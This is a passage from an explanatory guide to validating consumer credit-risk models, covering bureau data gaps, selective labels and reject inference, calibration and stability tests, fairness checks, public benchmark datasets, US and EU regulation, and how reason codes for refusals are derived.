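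In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority compared what the three large credit bureaus held on the same people, mostly in 2019. The FCA expected about 48,600 people in its sample but found between 61,900 and 75,500 identities at each bureau, according to its *Credit Information Market Study Interim Report Annex 1* (2022). Part of the excess arose because bureaus kept several records for one person when they weren't sure the details matched. Most of the surplus records contain little data, so a lender that receives the wrong record may see an applicant with almost no credit history.

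The bureaus also receive different information. According to the FCA's *Credit Information Market Study* (2026), lenders still fail to report a significant volume of credit agreements to all three bureaus. In February 2026 the regulator proposed requiring any firm that shares data with one designated bureau to share it with all of them. Where gaps remain, two lenders using different bureaus can see different debts for the same applicant on the same day.

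### Noisier scores for people with thin files

A thin file contains little credit history. The FCA found that 45% of people with thin files at all three UK credit bureaus lived in the most deprived areas of England, compared with 29% of people with fuller files at all three.

Blattner and Nelson measured how this affects a credit score in the US, using bureau records for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. Their main measure, the AUC, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Among mortgage applicants, the AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. It was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

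They then tried to fix the gap by changing the model. Using the records of 364,979 applicants, they trained a separate model for each group, and in another test gave the groups equal weight. They tried both approaches with a simple statistical model and with tree-based models that could use 219 items from the credit report, but the gap barely changed. About half of it came from the content of the files, because poorer and minority applicants more often had short histories, past defaults or only one kind of loan. The other half was mostly among people with no recorded default, and adding data on payday loans didn't reduce it.

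Two applicants can both have a well-calibrated probability of default (PD) of 14% even when the lender knows less about one of them. For an applicant with a thin file, the 14% may well be an average over people whose real chances of default are 5% and 25%. To tell these people apart, the lender needs more information, such as rent payments or a bank statement, which a better algorithm will not supply.

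### Nobody sees how declined applicants would have repaid

Suppose 10,000 people apply. The lender approves 6,000, of whom 4% default, and declines 4,000, of whom 15% would have defaulted. The default rate for all applicants would be

(6,000 × 4% + 4,000 × 15%) / 10,000 = (240 + 600) / 10,000 = 8.4%

The lender's records show the 240 defaults and a rate of 4%. The 600 never happened, so no real lender has the 15% figure. This is the selective labels problem, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes as a loop in which the model scores an applicant and the lender observes repayment only if the score clears the cut-off.

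The check should include people who never got a loan, because refusals that are right on average can still exclude good borrowers. At a PD of 15%, the expected profit per loan is −240. But the 4,000 people refused might consist of 3,000 with a true PD of 18% and 1,000 with a true PD of 6%, which also averages 15%. Each loan to someone in the smaller group would have earned an expected 264, so by refusing all 1,000 the lender would have given up 264,000 in expected profit.

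Overrides can make the problem worse. Say 500 applicants have a recent missed payment. Officers read their bank statements and approve the 100 whose finances look healthiest, and five of these default. If the lender had approved all 500, 100 would have defaulted. The next model trains on the approved loans, without the bank statements. Because the officers chose well, it puts the PD after a missed payment at 5% instead of 20%, and it then automatically approves all applicants with a recent missed payment. Of the 400 whom the officers would have turned away, 95 default, and the lender loses 292,000 on the group.

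### Ways to fill the gap

Reject inference methods estimate the missing outcomes from data the lender already has. In a common version, the analyst fits a model to the approved loans, uses it to predict how the declined applicants would have done, adds those predictions to the data and refits the model. This requires little more than the analyst's time. It assumes that approved and declined applicants with the same recorded facts repay at the same rate, which is false in the missed-payment example. Even when the assumption holds, the gain can be modest. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) recovered more than 22% of what a model lost by training on accepted applicants alone, in simulations built to satisfy the assumption.

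A more ambitious method drops that assumption and uses a shadow variable, a recorded fact that helps predict repayment but did not itself affect who got a loan. The 2013 study of the German bank used the number of months at the current address. It estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for a good risk than for a bad one with the same recorded facts. Bücker found that time at the address hardly predicted repayment, and that the data were consistent with any figure from 1.6 to about 630,000.

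Choosing a better variable would not have solved the study's problem. A lender builds its scorecard from variables that predict default, and those variables then influence who gets a loan. Bücker proves that under these conditions, within the kind of model the lender uses, no variable can predict default without also influencing who gets a loan. An exception is a variable that affects default in a way the scorecard can't represent, for example if very short and very long tenures were both risky but the scorecard allowed only a straight-line relationship. The same search in 1.8 million LendingClub applications also found no usable variable.

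Bücker also tried a weaker assumption about the bank's existing customers, that a good applicant was at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one with the same recorded facts. Nine of the scorecard's coefficients had appeared statistically significant. Under this assumption, and allowing for sampling error, only the coefficient for the worst bureau class was still certain to have the right sign. A cut-off based on the other eight would be hard to defend.

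Outcomes from other lenders provide real evidence about declined applicants. A year or two after declining them, the lender checks bureau data to see whether they defaulted on other debt. Blattner and Nelson could do this for nearly all rejected mortgage applicants, and they confirmed that among approved applicants, default on other loans was closely associated with mortgage default. This approach assumes that someone who kept up a car loan would also have kept up the loan they were denied, although the extra 10,000 of debt might have caused them to default. The lender has to pay for the bureau data and needs a legal ground for using it on people who never became customers. The method is least informative about people with thin credit files, who may have no other loans.

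The third remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would decline and track whether they repay. This is the only way to measure the missing outcomes directly. Officers must not pick the promising cases, and the lender must treat these loans like any others. With the 4,000 declined applicants above, the lender would lose an expected 24,000 on 100 random approvals and see about 15 defaults, which would only place the true default rate between about 8% and 22%. Approving 400 would cost an expected 96,000 and narrow the range to about 11.5% to 18.5%.

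A cheaper design samples only people just above the cut-off. At a PD of 12% each loan loses an expected 72, so 400 of them cost 28,800. These loans show whether the cut-off is in the right place, which is what the lender most needs to know, but they provide no information about people with a PD of 30%. The sample should also stay small and near the cut-off because some of the borrowers will default and suffer for it, and because in the EU the lender must still conclude that each of them is likely to repay.

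Lenders sometimes run a version of this experiment by accident. US banks lend more freely just before regulators examine how well they serve their local communities, and Blattner and Nelson used the extra loans to estimate how borderline applicants repay. Some banks also run a second model on applications that the first one declined, according to FinRegLab. Any resulting loans add useful data, but they go only to applicants the second model approved, so the data don't represent everyone the first model declined.

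### What EU law requires of the data

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, and for credit scoring it will apply from 2 December 2027. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The developer must also record where the data came from and how staff labelled and cleaned it, state any assumptions about what it measures, look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and identify gaps. A lender that has done and documented the checks above has already done much of this work.

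The bank capital rules are older and more specific, but they cover only banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital. Such a bank must vet its data for accuracy, completeness and appropriateness, and it generally needs at least five years of history for retail PDs. Under the EBA's guidelines on PD estimation, it should compare the sample with its current portfolio, including the definition of default, the mix of risk characteristics and the lending standards. Where the data falls short, the bank must correct the estimate if it can and add a margin of conservatism by raising the PD to allow for the remaining uncertainty.

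These rules treat selective labels differently. The capital rules require data that represents the bank's actual borrowers, because their loans are the ones that can lose it money. The 6,000 approved applicants could satisfy that test. The AI Act requires data that suits the system's purpose, which for a credit model is to judge applicants, including the other 4,000. No court has yet said how representative the data must be to count as "sufficiently representative" here, but a lender that relies on its capital validation to meet Article 10 is taking a risk.

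### Check this applicant's inputs

To check whether the 85% card balance is right, a reviewer needs to see the values the model received, with their dates, next to the application form and the bureau file. A screen that shows only the latest figures isn't enough, because they may have changed since the decision.

1. Confirm that the file belongs to the applicant. Compare the name, date of birth and past addresses, and ask about any account the applicant doesn't recognise. US bureaus sometimes accept a match even when the Social Security number differs, the FTC notes, if the other details fit well enough.
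2. If the file is surprisingly thin, check whether the bureau has a second record for the same person, or ask another bureau.
3. Compare each input with a document. An annual income typed into a monthly field is easy to see on a payslip. A card that appears to be at its limit may only be missing its credit limit in the bureau's data.
4. Look at what has changed since the bureau's last update, including changes for the worse.
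5. Correct the input, run the model again and keep both results.

The fourth step matters for the applicant with the paid-off card. The bank statement shows that the balance is zero, but the reviewer should also ask where the money came from. Paying from savings reduces what the applicant owes, while paying with a new loan taken out last week only moves the debt to an account the bureau hasn't recorded yet. The statement should also show the applicant's name and the same account number as the bureau file. An electronic copy direct from the bank is safer than one the applicant has uploaded.

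If the money came from savings and the corrected PD is 9%, the model now approves the loan, so the reviewer has corrected an input without overriding the model. The 9% is still approximate because it is based on past borrowers whose bureau files were also up to a month out of date. Some whose files showed a zero balance had already started spending again, and some at 85% had just paid off their cards. A lender that routinely replaces bureau balances with fresh ones should check whether the model is still calibrated on the fresh figures.

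## Test the model against outcomes and benchmarks

Correcting the card balance lowered the applicant's PD from 14% to 9%, below the break-even point of 10.7%. That supports approving the loan only if about nine in every 100 borrowers given a 9% PD go on to default, and accurate inputs don't guarantee this. The lender has to compare past predictions with what borrowers did, and it should test the model's ranking of borrowers and its calibration separately.

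### Measure how well the model ranks borrowers

Suppose a lender made seven loans. The two borrowers who defaulted had PDs of 14% and 5%, and the five who repaid had PDs of 2%, 3%, 4%, 8% and 20%.

To get the AUC, compare each defaulter with each borrower who repaid, which gives ten pairs. The defaulter at 14% ranks as riskier than four of the five good payers, and the one at 5% ranks as riskier than three. The model orders seven of the ten pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.7. The Gini coefficient is the same measure on a different scale, 2 × AUC − 1, which here gives 0.4. Random guessing has a Gini of 0 instead of an AUC of 0.5. (A vendor who quotes a Gini of 0.5 and one who quotes an AUC of 0.75 are making the same claim.)

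The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap, across all possible cut-offs, between the share of defaulters refused and the share of good payers refused. Refusing everyone at 5% or above would refuse both defaulters and two of the five good payers, a gap of 100% − 40%, or 60 points. No other cut-off gives a larger gap, so the KS is 60. At the lender's real cut-off of 10.7%, the gap is only 50% − 20%, or 30 points. A high KS therefore doesn't show that the model separates the two groups well at the cut-off the lender uses.

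All three measures depend only on the order of the PDs. If a fault doubled every PD, the measures would not change, but the good payer at 8% would be given 16% and refused. Conversely, in a portfolio where 4% of borrowers default, a model that gives everyone a PD of 4% has the right average but cannot rank borrowers, so its AUC is 0.5.

A model can rank borrowers well and still predict too few defaults. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best, with an average AUC of 0.764, but it predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. Its developer trains it in advance on artificial tables, and it then predicts from a lender's past loans without further training. Logistic regression ranked borrowers less well but was off by only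 0.08 points on average. CatBoost, a tree-based method, predicted too many defaults, by 1.27 points.

Baesens and colleagues consider underprediction less of a problem for approving loans than for a bank's internal risk ratings. That is true if the lender simply approves the best-ranked 60% of applicants. The lender in the running example compares each PD with a break-even figure, and an error of 1.42 points would cost it about 80 a loan. (The average default rate in those datasets was 22%, so the error could well be smaller at a lender where 4% default.)

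Poor calibration is easy to repair. Using loans that weren't used to train the model, the analyst fits a curve that converts predicted default rates into observed ones, then applies it to new predictions. This barely changes the ranking of applicants, so it can't fix a model that ranks them badly.

### Test whether the predicted default rate is right

Say the lender made 1,000 loans with a predicted PD of 4%, and 52 borrowers defaulted. If the PD was right, the lender should have expected

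1,000 × 0.04 = 40 defaults

with a standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation, of

√(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) = 6.2

The result is therefore (52 − 40) / 6.2 = 1.94 standard deviations too high. Statisticians call this number z. A correct model produces a z beyond 1.96 in either direction about one time in 20, so this model narrowly passes by the usual standard. But a lender that worries only about too many defaults would use a one-sided test, where the equivalent limit is 1.64, and the model would fail. The lender should choose the test before it sees the result.

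The 52 defaults are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3.8% to 6.6%, so a narrow pass isn't evidence that 4% is right. More loans would narrow this range. With 208 defaults in 4,000 loans, the observed rate would still be 5.2%, but z would be 3.9, which would be strong evidence that the true rate is above 4%.

At a default rate of 5.2%, these loans are still expected to make money, but 309 each instead of 376. The losses would be on loans near the cut-off. If the model understates every PD by the same proportion, a predicted 9% is really 11.7%, and the loan to the applicant with the corrected card balance has an expected loss of 55.

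The calculation also assumes that borrowers default independently. If a factory that employs 30 of them closes, several may default together, so the true standard deviation is larger than 6.2 and 52 defaults are less surprising. A recession has the same effect on a larger scale. One bad year therefore isn't enough to conclude that the model was badly built.

Errors in different PD bands can also cancel out in the total. Suppose half of the 1,000 loans had a PD of 2% and half had a PD of 6%, and 20 borrowers defaulted in each half. The total of 40 matches the prediction, but the 2% half defaulted at twice the predicted rate (z = 3.2). Both halves also defaulted at the same 4% rate, so the model's PDs didn't separate riskier borrowers from safer ones. The lender should therefore run the test in each PD band, especially the bands just below the cut-off. It can't test the bands above the cut-off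 without outcomes for declined applicants, which is the selective labels problem again.

### Test on loans made later

Analysts usually build a model on part of the loan data and test it on the rest, perhaps 30%. If the model does much worse on the test loans than on the loans used to build it, it has overfitted, meaning it has picked up chance patterns in the sample that don't recur. This test is necessary, but the test loans come from the same months as the others, so it can't show how well the model will perform in a later year.

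An out-of-time test checks a model on loans made after the ones used to build it. Suppose a lender wants to know how a model built on 1 January 2025 would have performed. On that date, the lender knew the full 12-month outcomes only for loans made up to the end of 2023. It should therefore build the model on those loans, leave out loans made in 2024, and test the model on loans from the first half of 2025, whose outcomes were complete by mid-2026.

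People often forget to leave a gap between the training loans and the test loans. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, a review of public credit data by staff of the AI company zypl.ai, point to a well-known benchmark that trains models on LendingClub loans issued before 2016 and tests them on loans from 2016. Nobody building a model at the end of 2015 could have known how the loans made that autumn would end. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) handles the same lender's data better, training on loans from 2007 to 2015 and testing on loans from 2017 and 2018. Even that gap is short, because LendingClub's loans ran for three or five years.

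Leaving a year of recent loans out of the training data usually lowers the model's test score, but the lower score is more realistic because a model in daily use is always applied to loans newer than its training data.

### Notice a change in applicants before the defaults arrive

While the lender waits for outcomes, it can check whether current applicants still resemble those in the reference data. The most common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides the scores into bands and compares the share of current applicants in each band with the share in the reference data. For each band, the analyst multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds the results to get the PSI.

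| Band | Share when the model was built | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 20% | 15% | 0.0144 |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0.0021 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 22% | 0.0019 |
| 5 (riskiest) | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |
| PSI | | | about 0.03 |

By the usual rule, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher may mean rebuilding the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traced these thresholds to an example in a 1994 book by Lewis, who didn't derive them from any particular size of error or sample.

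Ignoring sample size is a serious flaw. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants hadn't changed. With 50 applicants in ten bands, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of the runs by chance. They also simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.1, and with 500 applicants the index almost never reached 0.25. An index that works should report about 0.1 in that case, but this means that a lender that waits for 0.25 will fail to act on a fairly large change.

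An ordinary significance test has the opposite fault. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sample of 100,000 in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The test decisively rejects stability, though the change is too small to matter to a lender. The paper suggests measuring how much the two distributions overlap, which is easier to explain to a manager. In the table above, the overlap is 93%, so 7% of applicants would have to move to another band to restore the old pattern. Potgieter and colleagues instead propose that the lender decide how large a change it can tolerate in any band, say five percentage points, and then calculate the alarm level for its sample size.

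The PSI also doesn't show whether a shift is towards safer or riskier bands, as Folpmers, a risk consultant at Deloitte, points out. Suppose the five bands have PDs of 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 10%. The shift in the table raises the average PD from 4.6% to 5.1%, which means about 11% more defaults. If the same shift had gone towards the safest band, the average would have fallen to 4.1%, and the PSI would still be 0.03. So a lender should always check the average PD as well as the PSI. The average isn't enough by itself, because changes in two characteristics can offset each other and leave it unchanged.

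When the population stability index (PSI) moves, someone has to find out why. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender checks everyone's credit file for a marketing campaign, which adds an enquiry to every file. A scorecard that treats recent enquiries as a bad sign then rates everybody as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. In the reverse case, which is worse, unemployment rises but the application forms look the same as before, so the PSI stays near zero while the predicted probabilities of default (PDs) become too low.

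### Keep a simpler model for comparison

A challenger is a second model that the lender runs on the same applications but doesn't use to decide them. If the main model combines several hundred decision trees, a logistic regression is a good challenger because an analyst can read its weights directly. The comparison is fair only if both models are tested on the same loans, using the same definition of default.

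The difference in AUC is hard to convert into money, so it is more useful to look at the applicants for whom the models give different decisions. Out of 10,000 applicants, the main model might approve 300 whom the simpler challenger would refuse. If 15 of them (5%) default, the lender earns about 96,000 from these loans. If 36 (12%) default, the lender loses money on them. There may be another 300 whom only the challenger would approve, but the lender has no outcomes for them.

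A more complex model can be worth having. FinRegLab reports that in earlier simulations, machine learning let lenders approve up to 4% more applicants at realistic risk limits. The lender should still weigh any gain against having refusals that are harder to explain. The gain may be very small if the lender has only a few hundred past loans.

Disagreement between the models can also help a reviewer with a single application. If the trees give an applicant a PD of 14% and the logistic regression gives 8%, the reviewer has a reason to check the inputs behind the difference, though the lower figure isn't necessarily right.

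### Test the results by group

A model can pass every test above and still be wrong about one group of applicants. The lender should therefore repeat the ranking and calibration tests for each group it can lawfully identify, and compare approval rates. These tests can miss large errors when a group is small. If a group has 100 loans, a predicted default rate of 4% and a true rate of 8%, a test with the usual limit of 1.96 will miss the error nearly half the time. The lender may need several years of loans, or loans from several products, before a pass is good evidence that the model is accurate for a small group.

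The French banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), distinguishes between disparity, bias and discrimination, and stresses that calling a disparity discrimination requires a judgement about norms and context. A lender that approves 60% of one group and 40% of another has a disparity. If the second group also defaults less often than the model predicts, the model is overstating that group's risk. The lender can correct that error whether or not a court would call it discrimination.

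In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tested models that used no sensitive characteristics, measuring both accuracy and group differences. The data were 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within 12 months. Alcarva compared a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group with the other applicants, mainly using the disparate-impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the other's.

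| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

If the lender approves 60% of the other applicants, a ratio of 0.67 means it approves about 40% of the marginalised group, and 0.58 means about 35%. Real differences in default rates could explain part of such a gap, but even among people who would repay, the logistic regression's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the marginalised group. The neural network ranked applicants better but widened the gap in approvals.

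Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when the predictions are accurate. It raised the ratio to 0.84, and the resulting model still ranked applicants better than the plain logistic regression. Another method, reweighing, gives some past loans more weight in training so that group and outcome are no longer linked in the data. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. Both ratios are above 0.8, a rule-of-thumb threshold from US employment law. Alcarva concludes that improving fairness reduces accuracy less than people assume.

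That seems right for ranking, at least at this lender, but not for calibration. The logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.162. This score is the average squared difference between the PD and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so lower is better. If the test loans defaulted at the same 15.2%, a model that gave everyone a PD of 15.2% would have scored 0.129. On that assumption, the model's PDs were less accurate than a constant, even though it ranked people reasonably well. One possible cause is that the analyst added weight to the defaults in training, which is common and pushes PDs up. Before copying either remedy, a lender should check how it changes the PDs near the cut-off. The lender would also need to know which group each past applicant belonged to, which many lenders don't record.

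### What public datasets can and can't show

A lender with few loans of its own, or a vendor, may cite results on public data. The best-known public dataset is German Credit, which covers 1,000 loans from a German bank and bears little resemblance to current lending. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version, the loans date from 1973 to 1975, and one variable records whether the borrower had a landline. The original release has "severe errors in the coding information", so researchers who interpreted its categories often interpreted the wrong ones. Many fairness studies have used the data to compare men and women, but it can't support that comparison because single men share a code with women who weren't single.

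Whoever assembled the sample also made bad loans 30% of the total, a far higher share than the bank really had, so a PD estimated from the sample would be much too high for real applicants. The sample is small, too. If an analyst holds back 300 loans for testing, chance alone can easily move an AUC of 0.78 up or down by 0.03.

Comparisons that cover more methods and datasets are more reliable. In *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (2015), Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues tested 41 methods on eight datasets, using six measures of accuracy. Methods that combined many models did best, and several clearly beat logistic regression, so beating it was no longer enough to show that a new method was an advance.

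The 2026 results continue in that direction, with small gains. In the comparison by Baesens and colleagues, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best conventional method. That is 14 more correctly ordered pairs in every 1,000. They estimated a 43% probability that the two methods differ by less than 0.01 in AUC, which would make them equivalent in practice. The lead was larger with little data. With 750 loans, TabPFN-3 reached 0.700, against 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression.

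Liashkov and colleagues compared two simple models, one tree-based and one logistic regression, on 19 public datasets. To make the test more realistic, they presented applications one after another and let each model learn only from those whose outcomes would already have been known. With an ordinary random split, the tree-based model's AUC was 0.060 higher. With delayed outcomes, its lead shrank to 0.036, and it did better on only 11 of the 19 datasets. When fewer than 300 outcomes were known, logistic regression was slightly ahead. Neither model was tuned, so a skilled analyst could get better results from both.

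They also found that some public data reveals whether a loan defaulted. Among loans backed by the US Small Business Administration, 3.6% of those whose recorded term was a multiple of 12 months defaulted, compared with 87.7% of the others. Loans that ran their full course kept their original term, such as five or seven years, so a term that wasn't a whole number of years was a sign that something had gone wrong. A model can quickly learn this pattern. Records from Bondora, an Estonian online lender, contained 31 fields filled in after the decision. Only one looked suspicious by itself, with an AUC above 0.95, but the other 30 together predicted the outcome perfectly. A lender that screens its data only for single fields that predict the outcome suspiciously well would miss a leak like that.

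Liashkov and colleagues rejected seven more datasets, some because of their licences and others because the outcomes could be recovered from the inputs or followed an artificial rule. One of the seven, a set of home equity loans called HMEQ, is among the 14 datasets that Baesens and colleagues used. Another benchmark dropped HMEQ in September 2026 because duplicated records, number formats and missing values were enough to tell good loans from bad.

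A lender can't use public data, even clean data, to determine how a model will perform on its own applicants. In the tests with delayed outcomes, the same logistic regression had an AUC of 0.594 on one dataset and 0.849 on another. The differences between methods are tiny compared with that range. The datasets include Polish company bankruptcies and Indian vehicle loans, and default rates run from 3% to 41%. They also define default differently, and none of the data comes through the lender's own systems. Public data is good for checking that the code works and for choosing which methods to try. After that, the lender needs an out-of-time test on its own loans. Baesens and colleagues agree that shared evidence about a general model can't replace validation by the institution that uses it.

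### US guidance on testing since April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) covers most of these tests. The Fed issued it on 17 April together with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It replaced guidance from 2011 that had shaped how US banks check their models.

Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. They need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation for others to act on what they find. If a validator reports that 52 borrowers defaulted instead of 40 and nobody acts on the report, there has been no effective challenge.

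A bank should normally validate a model before first using it. Validation includes checking whether the design makes sense, comparing the outputs with real outcomes (outcomes analysis) and monitoring the model as products, customers and markets change. If a bank must use a model before validation is complete, it should consider limits, such as a cap on the number of loans. If results fall outside the bank's own thresholds, it should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. The guidance mentions out-of-time tests and comparison with other models as options, and sets no numerical limits for any of them.

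A bank that buys its model is still responsible for understanding it. The vendor may keep the code and training data secret, but the bank can ask what population the model was built on and compare the model's predictions with outcomes on its own loans. The 1,000-loan test above requires only the PD at the time of each decision and whether the borrower defaulted, so the bank can run it without seeing the code or training data.

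The guidance says it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may also need it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

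The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory. This includes scorecards and tree-based models, but not a fixed policy rule such as "no loans to anyone currently bankrupt". The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, because they are new and changing fast. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information on how banks use these systems. Until there is more specific guidance, banks should use their ordinary risk management to decide which controls to apply to them.

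*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticises this exclusion. It concedes that the 2011 guidance was a poor fit for large language models, but objects that the regulators removed it without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests these tools, and the bank will have to work out the answer alone. The piece also warns that when agents pass their results to one another, one mistake can spread through a whole process. The American Bankers Association, by contrast, welcomed the guidance for leaving room to innovate.

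The exclusion changes little for the PD model itself, since most credit models are neither generative nor agentic, but it leaves a gap in the steps around the model. Suppose a language model reads applicants' bank statements and passes their monthly income to the scorecard. The guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model. If the language model reads 2,400 as 24,000, the scorecard will correctly calculate a PD from the wrong income, and a validator who tests only the scorecard's formula won't find the error. The lender can catch such errors by having staff read a random sample of a few hundred statements and compare their figures with the ones the scorecard received.

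## Give reasons for a decision that are true to the model

If the language model had misread the income of 2,400 as 240, the scorecard would probably have refused the loan. A refusal letter that gave low income as a reason would have given the applicant a chance to spot the mistake. If the letter had cited the card balance instead, the applicant would have tried to fix the wrong problem. Each short statement in such a letter, called a reason code, names a factor that counted against the applicant. Reason codes are fairly easy to get right for a scorecard and much harder for a model made of several hundred decision trees.

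### Count the points lost on a scorecard

To find the main reason for refusing the applicant with 95 points, the lender looks for the item whose points fall furthest short of its reference score. The reference scores below are invented.

| Item | Applicant | Maximum | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with employer | 30 | 80 | 38 | 31 |
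| Missed payments | 55 | 55 | 42 | 46 |
| Card balance | 10 | 50 | 35 | 29 |

The applicant scored 50 points below the maximum on employment and 40 below it on the card, so employment is the main reason by that measure. But if it takes 25 years in one job to get 80 points, this lender would give almost everyone it refuses the same reason. Compared with either average, the card balance is clearly the main reason.

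US law accepts both averages. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) describes them in *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The comment also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results. Measuring from the maximum would probably fail that test here.

A scorecard's total is the sum of its items, so the shortfalls are exact. They show that the scorecard deducts points for a high card balance, not that a high balance causes people to default. They also can't show that the bureau's balance is a month old, but an applicant who has just paid off the card will notice that the figure is out of date when the letter mentions the balance.

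### Divide the difference with Shapley values

A set of decision trees has no points to compare, so lenders often use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Lenders use them to divide the difference between this applicant's PD and a comparison applicant's PD among the factors.

Suppose a model gives a probability of default (PD) of 3% to someone with a low card balance and a long credit history. A high balance alone raises the PD to 4%, and a short history alone raises it to 7%. An applicant with both has a PD of 14%, which leaves an increase of 11 percentage points to divide between the two factors.

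1. Change the balance first. The PD rises from 3% to 4%, and then the short history takes it to 14%. The balance gets 1 point and the history 10.
2. Change the history first. The PD rises from 3% to 7%, and then the high balance takes it to 14%. The history gets 4 points and the balance 7.
3. Average the two orders. The balance gets 4 points and the history 7.

Twenty factors can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so software either samples some of the orders or uses a shortcut that works for tree-based models.

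The contributions always add up to the full difference, so they look more informative than they are. Nobody could tell from the 4 and the 7 that a high balance is nearly harmless for someone with a long history. The points are also split among related factors. If a model counts inquiries in three slightly different ways and each gets 2 points, a balance with 4 points ranks first, even though inquiries contributed 6 in total. Grouping such factors before ranking them helps.

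Jain, Bowden and Cummins (2024), in *Promoting fairness and exploring algorithmic discrimination in financial decision making*, applied Shapley values to US mortgage decisions. They concentrated on how much each factor mattered across many loans, which is useful for finding possible discrimination but can't explain an individual refusal. As outsiders, they had little choice but to train their own models on public data about loan decisions, so their Shapley values describe those models, which may be quite different from what a lender used.

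Their paper recounts a well-known case in which a general answer wasn't enough. In 2019 David Hansson was offered an Apple Card limit 20 times higher than his wife Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that it didn't base decisions on factors like gender. Even if that was true, it didn't explain why her limit was so low.

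### Choose the comparison group before looking at the reasons

A second applicant has a PD of 14%, from a logistic regression with only three factors. Logistic regression adds up contributions to the log-odds of default, the natural logarithm of PD / (1 − PD). In this model, the log-odds rise by 0.02 for each percentage point of credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use) and by 0.3 for each recent inquiry (the record a lender leaves on the file when someone applies for credit). They fall by 0.05 for each year of credit history. The applicant has a utilisation of 80%, three recent inquiries and four years of history.

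For a model like this, the usual kind of Shapley value is the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group average. If the average utilisation among all applicants is 60%, utilisation contributes 0.02 × (80 − 60) = 0.40. The table gives each contribution, with the group's average in brackets.

| Factor | Applicant | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants | Compared with applicants who just passed |
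|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 80% | 0.40 (60%) | 1.00 (30%) | 0.10 (75%) |
| Recent inquiries | 3 | 0.60 (1) | 0.60 (1) | 0.30 (2) |
| Years of history | 4 | 0.20 (8) | 0.40 (12) | 0 (4) |

The model, the applicant and the arithmetic are the same in every column, but the reasons change with the comparison group. The main reason is inquiries when the applicant is compared with all applicants, and utilisation when the comparison is with approved applicants. History isn't a reason at all when the comparison is with people who just passed.

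The CFPB's commentary describes comparing an applicant with all applicants or with those who just passed, but not with all approved applicants. A lender that uses approved applicants would have to show that its results are substantially similar to those of one of these methods, but in this example it would name a different main reason. If the model had three factors, the lender could list them all, but with 40, the factors listed in the letter depend on the comparison group.

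A lender should therefore choose the group in advance and record its choice. Otherwise, someone will eventually pick whichever group gives the least embarrassing reasons. The lender should also record when it calculated the averages. If people shop around more and the average number of inquiries among all applicants rises from one to two, the contribution from inquiries falls to 0.30 and utilisation becomes the main reason, even though this applicant's file has not changed.

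### Find the smallest change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation shows the applicant what would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell popularised the idea in a 2018 paper, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog essay on refusals by AI. The method is to rerun the model with changed inputs and search for the smallest change that brings the PD below the cut-off.

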